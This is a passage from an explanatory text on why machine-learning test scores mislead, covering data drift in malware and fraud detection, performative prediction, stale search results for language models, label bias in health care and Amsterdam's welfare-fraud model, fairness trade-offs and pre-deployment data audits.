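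Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained twelve detectors on malicious and legitimate domain names from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on names from each year from 2020 to 2025. The malicious names came from an archive that reconstructs the output of real malware, and the legitimate ones came from lists of popular websites. The table gives error rates for four of the detectors in 2020, 2023 and 2025.

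| Detector | Legitimate names flagged | Malicious names missed |
|---|---|---|
| Endgame (2016) | 3.8% → 4.7% → 12.0% | 5.0% → 6.8% → 7.5% |
| MIT (2016) | 2.3% → 2.8% → 7.1% | 7.0% → 8.9% → 10.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (2024) | 19.9% → 20.0% → 20.0% | 19.1% → 19.2% → 19.3% |
| DRIFT, the researchers' own | 3.3% → 4.0% → 9.7% | 4.0% → 4.7% → 6.7% |

The first two detectors and DRIFT got worse on both measures. Adjusting the threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other, so no threshold could restore both 2020 rates. The fine-tuned language model barely changed, but it was by far the least accurate, so its stability is of little use, as with the perceptron on the portraits.

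DRIFT was worse at detecting names from new algorithms. The training data contained 65 malware families, and another 83 appeared only in later years. DRIFT missed 14.4% of the names from these new families, compared with about 5% of all malicious names. Some of the new names are easy to pronounce, so they resemble the names of real websites. This is consistent with attackers trying to evade detection, although the archive does not record their motives.

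The rise in false alarms has a different cause, because the owners of legitimate websites are not trying to fool anyone. Lee and colleagues attribute it to new naming trends. But some of the apparent drift may come from how the researchers assembled the data, because most of the rise came in 2024, and the dataset had also changed by then. One of the two lists of popular websites had closed in 2022, and the number of legitimate names collected per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024. The number of malware families in the archive jumped from 81 to 148 in 2024, after years of slow growth.

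Detectors retrained on a recent year's data started with low error rates but deteriorated again within a year or two. Lee and colleagues also tried training a new detector each year on all the data so far, and updating the existing detector with only the latest year's data. Both methods improved performance, and updating generally worked better, perhaps because old names dominate the accumulated data. Either method needs a steady supply of correctly labelled new names.

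Retraining helped even less in a study of card fraud. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a detector on the earliest 60% of a public dataset of card transactions and tested it on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The detector was an *isolation forest*, which flags transactions that differ from most others and does not use fraud labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. Retraining on newer data raised the final score to 0.22 at best.

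Ozechi found no evidence that fraudsters had learned to evade the detector. More than half of the input features drifted significantly in every period, but the relation between the inputs and fraud did not detectably change, and a model trained on fraud labels showed no significant loss of performance. The detector more likely lost accuracy because ordinary transactions changed, which made being unusual a poorer sign of fraud. This would also explain why retraining helped so little, since it updates what an isolation forest treats as normal but adds no information about which transactions are fraudulent.

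Fraud was also somewhat rarer in the later periods than in the first, which lowers the F1 score even if a detector is just as good at telling fraud from honest payments. The result comes from one dataset and one rather weak detector, so it is limited evidence about the systems that banks use. The domain-name study is better evidence that models lose accuracy against adversaries, because it showed that new malware families raised the number of misses.

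### When the model changes its own data

A model's predictions can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative*. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the applicant becomes more likely to default.

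In ordinary machine learning the distribution of the data is fixed. Perdomo and colleagues instead write it as $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. An organisation that retrains its model after each round of use then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced, but using it changes the data again.

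Suppose a bank predicts the same default risk $\theta$ for every applicant and sets its interest rate accordingly. If it predicted no risk, 10% of borrowers would default, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate, which is therefore $0.1+0.5\theta$. A prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 15%. The bank retrains and predicts 15%, which leads to a default rate of 17.5%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates rise toward 20%. A model that predicts 20% is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining would give the same model again.

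If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would go from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, and would keep rising until everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two models' parameters differ by a distance $d$, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions they produce is at most $\varepsilon d$. This is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. In the bank example, with half the squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so retraining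 settles when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2.

If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose a model predicts whether a road will be congested and every driver acts on the prediction. If it predicts congestion, drivers stay away and the road is clear, so the retrained model predicts a clear road. Drivers then return and the road is congested again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar, simple mathematical example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

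A stable model can still be a poor one. In the bank example, the stable model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts a 20% default rate and 20% of borrowers default. But the bank's predictions have doubled the default rate. The model's average squared error is 0.16, whereas always predicting zero would keep the default rate at 10% and give an error of 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, the stable model is close to the best one when the data respond weakly to the model. When the response is stronger, the two can differ greatly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining settles on the model with the highest loss.

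The theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the organisation uses it. Real lending also depends on the economy and on what other banks do, so the condition is more useful for understanding retraining than for predicting whether a particular system will settle.

Performative effects complicate any test of a model in use. If a hospital's warning system leads doctors to treat a patient earlier, the patient may avoid intensive care, and the warning will look like a mistake. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but does not model it. Such effects are unlikely to explain most of System A's overestimation, because the outcome's frequency stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. For the intercept to fall as far as it did, the average predicted risk must have risen to roughly 12%. Successful treatment could account for the gap between predicted and observed risk only if patients had also become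 sicker.

In other cases the model changes what people record without changing what happens. Ensign et al. (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied systems that use crime records to decide where to send police. Patrols record the crimes they find in an area, the new records make the area look more dangerous, and the system sends more patrols there.

For example, two districts might have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the system sends its only patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol records one crime. After 100 days the first district has 160 recorded crimes and the second still has 40. The first district's share of recorded crimes has risen from 60% to 80%, although both districts have the same amount of crime.

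Dividing patrols in proportion to the records does not solve the problem. The first district would get 60% of the patrols and produce about 60% of the new records, so the original imbalance would persist. If one district had slightly more crime than the other, its share of the patrols would gradually approach 100%, far more than the difference in crime justifies.

Reports from residents reach the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but can't remove it on their own. They also showed that changing the system's inputs can prevent the loop and let the system learn the true crime rates. In the example, the police could divide the number of crimes patrols find in each district by the time they spend there. This works only if they patrol both districts at least occasionally.

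The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who found that PredPol, a commercial system, identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots and so reinforced existing inequities. The mathematical model explains how patrols and records can reinforce each other, but not how strong the effect is in a particular city, which depends on how closely officers follow the system and how much crime residents report.

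### Language models and events after training

A language model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Re-Search* (2026) lists cutoffs of January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4 and August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although both models came out in 2026. Such dates are approximate. DeepSeek's documentation suggests a cutoff of about May 2025 for its V4-Flash model, but an audit of the model's behaviour estimated July 2025.

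Questions about current facts are subject to concept shift, because the same question can have a different correct answer next month. Search tools address this by giving the model new information, much as adding education data fixed the employment model in the earlier test with census data. This works only if the search finds the right pages and the model uses them correctly.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 difficult questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. The table shows the accuracy of two models with different search tools.

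| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Anthropic's search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

Qwen, the weaker model, did better with every tool. GPT-5.4 improved greatly with OpenAI's own search but did worse with the other three tools than with no search. Only 21 of the questions referred to 2026, so GPT-5.4 could have answered many of them from its training data. For such questions, poor search results can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

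To find out why models with search still failed, Hu and colleagues gave them the pages that contained the answer, first alone and then mixed with other search results. In 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, the model still answered wrongly in at least one of these tests. Only 27.8% involved a failure to find the right pages (some involved both problems), so better search alone would not fix most of these errors.

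Outdated pages reduced accuracy less than some other distractions did. In a further test, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it had only the right pages and 64.6% when Hu and colleagues added outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 55.6% with other pages that were on topic but did not answer the question. Adding false or misleadingly redated pages reduced it to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses, some of which looked suspicious, reduced it to 34.0%. Always choosing the newest page works well against outdated information but fails when a newer page is irrelevant or false.

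Tests also go out of date when facts change this quickly. Of the errors Hu and colleagues found in the benchmark's official answers, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed.

Outdated pages can do more harm when a model has no current page to compare them with. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policy in which official advice or rules had been reversed. They gave models an outdated document on questions the models had already answered correctly. When not told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When told to follow it, they abandoned 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently under the same instruction.

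These error rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which neither study tested. The experiments do suggest that it would help to tell models when old advice stopped applying. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the same old document with different current dates, but the date alone made little difference to the answers. When they also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in at least 47. Web pages seldom state when their advice expired, so a search system usually has to rely on publication dates. When pages were ranked partly by date, outdated documents overturned a smaller share of correct answers (4.6 to 10 percentage points less), but only when the dates were accurate.

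## Bias in labels and past decisions

The third premise behind a test score is that the label measures what matters. Data from the right people and the right year can still fail this condition, because someone chose which outcome to record and whose outcomes to find out. People usually call the result "bias", but the word has several meanings, and a remedy for one kind may not fix another.

### Three meanings of bias

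Suppose a company keeps data on what it pays its staff, and men and women there do the same work.

Bias can mean *systematic error*, where recorded values tend to miss the truth in the same direction. If a company's payroll software adds $1,000 to every salary it records, the data have this bias, even though the error is the same for men and women and the company may pay them equally.

Another meaning of bias is *unequal error across groups*. For example, clerks might copy the women's salaries from handwritten forms and get them wrong by $3,000 on average, too high as often as too low, while the men's salaries come straight from the bank. The errors cancel out, so there is no systematic error, and the company may again pay everyone equally, but the women's records are much less reliable than the men's.

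The last meaning of bias is *faithful recording of an injustice*. For example, a company might pay women $5,000 less than men for the same work and record every salary correctly. Better record-keeping would not remove the gap from the data, and a model that predicts pay accurately will predict less for women than for men doing the same work.

The kind of bias in a dataset also depends on what people use it to measure. In the last case, the salaries measure pay perfectly, but they have a systematic error that affects only women when people use them to measure how much each person's work is worth.

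### When the label stands for something else

*Label bias* is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider it present in virtually every real setting where organisations use predictive algorithms. In the best-known case, described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm in American health care that selects patients for programmes offering extra nurses and appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

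The programmes are for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year. Its inputs are insurance claims from the previous year and do not include race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at the same risk scores. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups, but not for health. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at any given score.

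The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

A simple example shows how accurate predictions of cost can misjudge need. Patients in group A cost $1,000 a year per unit of need. Patients in group B get less care and cost $700. A hospital predicts every patient's cost perfectly and flags those above $8,000. Patients in group A qualify once their need exceeds 8, but patients in group B qualify only above

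$$\frac{8000}{700}\approx 11.4.$$

Someone in group B with a need of 11 costs $7,700 and gets no help, while someone in group A with a need of 8.5 costs $8,500 and gets help. If need is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups, the hospital flags 60% of group A and 43% of group B.

This model would score perfectly on any test against recorded costs. In the notation used earlier, $R_Q$ is zero and the whole error is $R^{*}_Q-R_Q$. More training data would not help, and neither would removing group membership from the inputs, since each patient's past bills already reflect it. The hospital could divide group B's costs by 0.7, but it would know to do so only if someone had measured need.

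To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
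| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, and that group accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending.

The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

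Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model could know in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

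The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how sick the Black patients were. The sickest patients also may not be the ones who benefit most from the programme, although hospitals assume they are. These doubts are more about the size of the disparity than whether it exists, since blood tests and blood pressure showed it too.

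Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### Outcomes known only for some people

Every patient in the health care study had a label, but often a label exists only for people whom someone chose earlier. A lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant repays, and a welfare office must investigate an application to find out whether it contains serious errors. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a defendant can miss a court date only if a judge has released them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools for such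 decisions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) reports the same problem in research on medical tests, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial audits and wildlife conservation.

A held-out test can't show how a model performs on the people without labels. Let $s$ be the proportion of people whose outcome is known. The model's average loss over everyone is

$$R=s\,R_{\text{known}}+(1-s)\,R_{\text{unknown}},$$

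and a test on held-out labelled cases estimates only $R_{\text{known}}$. Suppose a lender approved 60% of past applicants and a new model is wrong about 10% of them. It could be wrong about none of the rejected applicants or about all of them, so its overall error rate lies somewhere between 6% and 46%. Testing it on a million more approved applicants would not narrow that range. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states the general result: without further assumptions, such data do not determine a model's average loss, nor some of the usual measures of disparity between groups.

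Estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid requires assumptions about how people made the earlier decisions. If the lender relied only on inputs that the new model also has, approved and rejected applicants with the same inputs should repay at the same rate. The difference between the two groups is then covariate shift, and approved applicants can stand in for rejected ones as long as some of them have similar inputs. But a loan officer may have turned people down for a reason nobody recorded, such as an applicant's remark about losing a job. Rejected applicants would then be riskier than approved ones with identical inputs. This is concept shift, which reweighting on the recorded inputs cannot correct.

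Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure the gap because the lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random. In this group, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of applicants approved in the usual way. Testing a credit model only on applicants approved in the usual way gave an AUROC estimate that was typically off by 0.12. Reweighting did not help. Repeatedly filling in rejected applicants' missing outcomes, using existing estimates of each applicant's risk, reduced the error to 0.01.

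Improving the model itself was harder. The best of nine corrections to the training data raised its AUROC on the random group only from 0.80 to 0.82. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so unrecorded reasons probably had little effect on them. In simulations where hidden information did affect approvals, Kozodoi and colleagues found that their method of estimating performance became less accurate but was still better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

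Selective labels can teach a model the opposite of the truth. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Doctors confirm this condition with an invasive test, and some forms of it do not show up on an ECG.

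Suppose a hidden form of the disease affects 10% of patients, regardless of their ECG result, and a visible form affects another 30% of those with an abnormal ECG. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90% of those with the hidden form, because their symptoms are worrying, but only 10% of those who are healthy.

| | Disease rate, normal ECG | Disease rate, abnormal ECG |
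|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 50% | 40% |
| Untested patients | 1% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG indicates more danger than an abnormal one, which is true for those patients but badly wrong for everyone else.

Schubert and colleagues found a reversal like this in data from an American emergency department. Using data from patients who had the invasive test, they trained three models to predict who would then get a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients, the models' AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients from 65,854 visits without testing, their AUROCs for a death or other serious cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

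The two sets of scores use different outcomes, so selection may not explain the whole drop. For instance, doctors may avoid operating on the frailest patients, which would teach a model to give low scores to people likely to die.

Schubert and colleagues also trained models on hospital patients in Chongqing, all of whom had received the invasive test, and applied them to the untested Americans. Models for heart attacks, including types that usually show on an ECG, scored 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.310. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted patients with heart attacks as negative cases when training the angina model, which could also have led it to give low scores to people in danger. The study is strong evidence that a model can fail completely outside the tested group, but the exact cause is less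 certain.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, from labels that depended on past decisions. The city designed it to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers had been doing. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a mistaken flag can do real harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using code and test results that the city released.

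Smart Check calculated a score from 15 inputs, including income, assets, housing, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications above 0.56. Amsterdam deliberately left out gender, age and nationality. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people it had chosen to investigate. More than half of them had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also acknowledged that the label was open to interpretation.

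The city wanted wrong flags to affect the same share of each group. On applications from 2021 and 2022, its first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Counting each problem case 1.25 times in the first group and 0.83 times in the second, and swapping those weights for the remaining cases, makes the rate 50% in both. Inputs that correlate with nationality then become weaker signs of a problem. On the city's test data, reweighting made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged almost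 equal. Lighthouse Reports found that it also widened a gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model, Smart Check, on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the project that November and went back to using caseworkers, whose bias remained uncorrected.

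Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible given how common problem cases were in the training data. The reversal is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and Smart Check had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 2.2-point difference would have had a standard error of 1.6 points. The Pulitzer Center article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model replaced them, so the city could not compare the two directly.

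The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as "out of use" but omits the results of the pilot. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally and judging applications better than staff.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The city's choice of fairness measure mattered because other measures gave different answers. These are the figures for the first model.

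| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people with no problem | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. The last measure showed the reverse, because a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were mistaken.

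This kind of conflict is hard to avoid when groups have different outcome rates. Let $p$ be the proportion of a group with the outcome, $t$ the proportion of those people whom the model flags, and $u$ the proportion of everyone else whom it flags. The odds that a flagged person has the outcome are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{u}.$$

Equal error rates require the model to flag the same share of people with the outcome ($t$), and the same share of people without it ($u$), in both groups. For a model that only flags people or doesn't, calibration requires flagged people to be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups. If the share of people with the outcome ($p$) differs between the groups, both conditions can hold only in special cases, such as when the model never flags anyone wrongly. For example, with $t=80\%$ and $u=20\%$, a flagged person has an 80% chance of having the outcome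 in a group where half of the people have it, but only a 50% chance in a group where a fifth do.

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes of every kind and can narrow the gaps on several measures at once. The formula only rules out closing all of them completely, with rare exceptions. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in holding that reducing a gap on one measure always widens it on another.

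The outcome rates depend on the labels. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had the label "investigation worthy". If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their bias would account for some of that difference. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot show whether such a difference comes from biased labels or from a real difference between the groups.

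### Whether representative data are enough

Some people hope that representative data will solve these problems. They argue that a model learns the patterns in its training data, so if the data match the population, the model will learn the population's true patterns and its predictions will not be biased against anyone.

The argument holds for the recorded outcome, provided the model is flexible enough to fit each group. Representative data can also prevent some of the errors caused by leaving groups out. But the argument fails if the label is biased. In the example with groups A and B, even if the hospital trained its model on every patient in the country, group B patients would still need to be sicker than group A patients to qualify. The manufacturer's check on 3.7 million patients came close to testing this in practice, and the disparity remained.

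Selective labels cause a different problem. A lender may have complete records of everyone who applied, but it can observe repayment only for the people it approved, so a representative set of applications does not give it a representative set of outcomes.

Representative data also can't remove bias when the data accurately record an injustice. A perfect sample of the company's salaries would show that it pays women less, and a model trained on that sample would predict lower pay for women. Whether this is a fault depends on the model's purpose. The prediction is useful for exposing the gap but would be harmful if used to set a new employee's salary.

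### Data or design

Researchers also disagree about whether bias comes mainly from data or also from how developers design their models. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise data, concluding that developers need better labels rather than new methods of fitting algorithms. Their experiment supports this, since changing the label alone nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

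But the hospital had recorded both costs and illnesses, and the manufacturer chose to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing a predictive algorithm. So part of the disagreement is about whether that choice counts as data or design.

The choice of inputs matters too, even when the label stays the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra inputs can make a model worse if the label is biased, though developers often include every available input on the assumption that more information can't hurt. Suppose police make an arrest for half of the crimes in a heavily patrolled district and a fifth of those in a lightly patrolled one. Two people, one from each district, have two past arrests each, so the first has probably committed about four crimes and the second about ten. If people's future offending tends to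 fall halfway between their own past and an average of four, the first will commit four more crimes and the second seven, leading to about 2 arrests for the first and 1.4 for the second. A model that knows the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who is less likely to offend. Without the district, it would at least rate them equally.

More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input can reduce the error on the true outcome. It does so if predictions are linear in that input and, among people with the same values of the other inputs, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They tested this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's patient data, using two models that predicted costs. One used only current health, while the other also used demographics and past costs. The simpler model selected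 more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

Bias can therefore come from a model's design as well as its data, but better design has limited effect without measurements of the true outcome. Whether to leave out an input depends on its correlation with that outcome, which developers usually can't observe. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their idea to 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate who would reoffend, and whether including the district improved the predictions depended on what they assumed about crime there. Where collecting the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, they suggest collecting it for a small group and using that group to choose the inputs.

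## Checking data before a model is deployed

Developers can find many of these faults before anyone relies on the model. An audit starts with checks that need only documents and ends with tests that need new data.

### Purpose and origin

Auditors first need a written statement of the target population, the setting and the decision the model will inform. Engineers from French transport and aerospace companies call the conditions of use the *operational design domain* in their guidelines, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020). For a camera system, these include the time of day, brightness and weather. Developers should be able to trace every training and test set back to this description.

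A statement of purpose can be enough to reveal a mismatch between the data and the model's intended use. For example, the photographs in the test of the British police face search were sharper than many that officers use. The statement also determines what counts as a fault in the data. Cappi and colleagues describe a set of pictures in which every cat is indoors with a food bowl and every dog is outdoors. The bowl is a misleading clue if the task is to tell cats from dogs, but a fair one if the task is to detect animals that are eating. However, a statement of purpose can't show what the data contain, and its writers may overlook a condition that matters.

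Next, auditors trace who collected each record, what equipment they used, what they discarded and who decided on the label. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show why this matters in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, using AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google's official store, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag as malicious come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who draws harmless and malicious apps at random will therefore get two groups that also differ in origin.

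Arp and colleagues measured how the source of apps affected the results of Drebin, a well-known malware detector. Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese markets, but only 84.6% when both came from Google's store. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Accuracy fell much less, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

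Tracing the records would have revealed the difference in origin, but only an experiment could show how much it mattered. Tracing also fails when nobody recorded the reason for a decision, for example, when a loan officer acts on something an applicant said.

### Comparing the data with the target population

Auditors can then compare the data's composition with a reference, such as a census or a hospital's admissions. Cappi and colleagues want test data to have the proportions expected in use, but they let developers add extra training examples of difficult or critical situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing. A mismatch in training data may therefore be deliberate and useful, even though the same mismatch in test data would distort the score.

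The reference data must describe the population the model will be used on, which for a police face search might be people under arrest instead of all residents. The comparison covers only characteristics that both sources record, and it can miss combinations of them. For example, a dataset might have the right share of women and the right share of people over 65, yet contain no women over 65.

Auditors can find such gaps by sampling inputs from the planned setting and checking whether each one has similar cases in the training data. LatticeFlow's *Data Representativeness*, a page from a company that sells AI testing tools, gives the example of a customer-service system whose training data contain plenty of questions like "How do I cancel my subscription?" but nothing close to a question about moving a subscription to another country. The company's tool scores the first question 1 and the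 second 0, then averages the scores over all questions. This average can hide a gap, since it is still 0.95 when one question in twenty is about something absent from the data and the rest score 1.

Whether the training data contains cases similar to a new one depends partly on how the tool measures similarity. With many input variables, almost every case is far from every other, so the auditor has to decide which differences matter. Even if the training data contains similar cases, their labels may be wrong, or the same outcomes may not follow in the new setting.

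Another way to compare inputs is to train a classifier to tell the training cases from cases in the planned setting. If its AUROC on held-out cases is near 0.5, it has found no difference. If the AUROC is much higher, the inputs it relies on show where the two sets differ. This can reveal unusual combinations, such as the missing older women, that comparing one characteristic at a time would overlook.

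The model may still work when the AUROC is high, because the classifier might be separating the two sets by something as minor as file format, just as the network described earlier used small clues to recognise an X-ray's hospital. A low AUROC doesn't prove that the model is safe, since the samples may be too small or the classifier too simple to reveal a difference. The method also can't detect concept shift, because it compares only inputs.

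### Checking the labels

Auditors can check labels by comparing a random sample of them with a better measure, such as an expert's reading or a blood test. If experts find 10 wrong labels in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Auditors should also compare errors across groups. The health care algorithm's cost label, for example, accurately recorded spending but understated the needs of Black patients.

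Cappi and colleagues describe a common shortcut of checking only the labels of cases where the model did worst. This finds isolated mistakes but can miss systematic ones, because a model trained on biased labels learns to reproduce the bias, and the affected cases then look like successes.

Removing doubtful cases also makes a test too easy. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) labels Android apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. It counts an app as malicious if at least four programs flag it and harmless if none do. It leaves out the apps in between, about 9% of the AndroZoo dataset, because including them might disadvantage detectors designed around a different labelling rule. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, since this makes the sample less like the cases a detector will meet in use.

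A label audit is only as reliable as the measure it checks the labels against, which may itself be a proxy. It also can't cover people whose outcomes nobody observed, unless the organisation collects those outcomes. The lender Monedo did this by approving some applicants at random.

### How many cases a subgroup test needs

A model can have a good overall score but perform poorly on a small group, so auditors calculate the error rate for each group separately. The 95% margin of error for each rate is about 1.96 times the standard error, $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, where $e$ is the group's observed error rate and $n$ is its number of test cases.

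The table applies this to an observed error rate of 10%. Its last column gives the chance that a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a difference between two groups of that size whose true error rates are 10% and 15%.

| Cases in each group | 95% margin around 10% | Chance of detecting 10% versus 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 12% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 33% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 92% |
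| 5,000 | ±0.8 points | over 99% |

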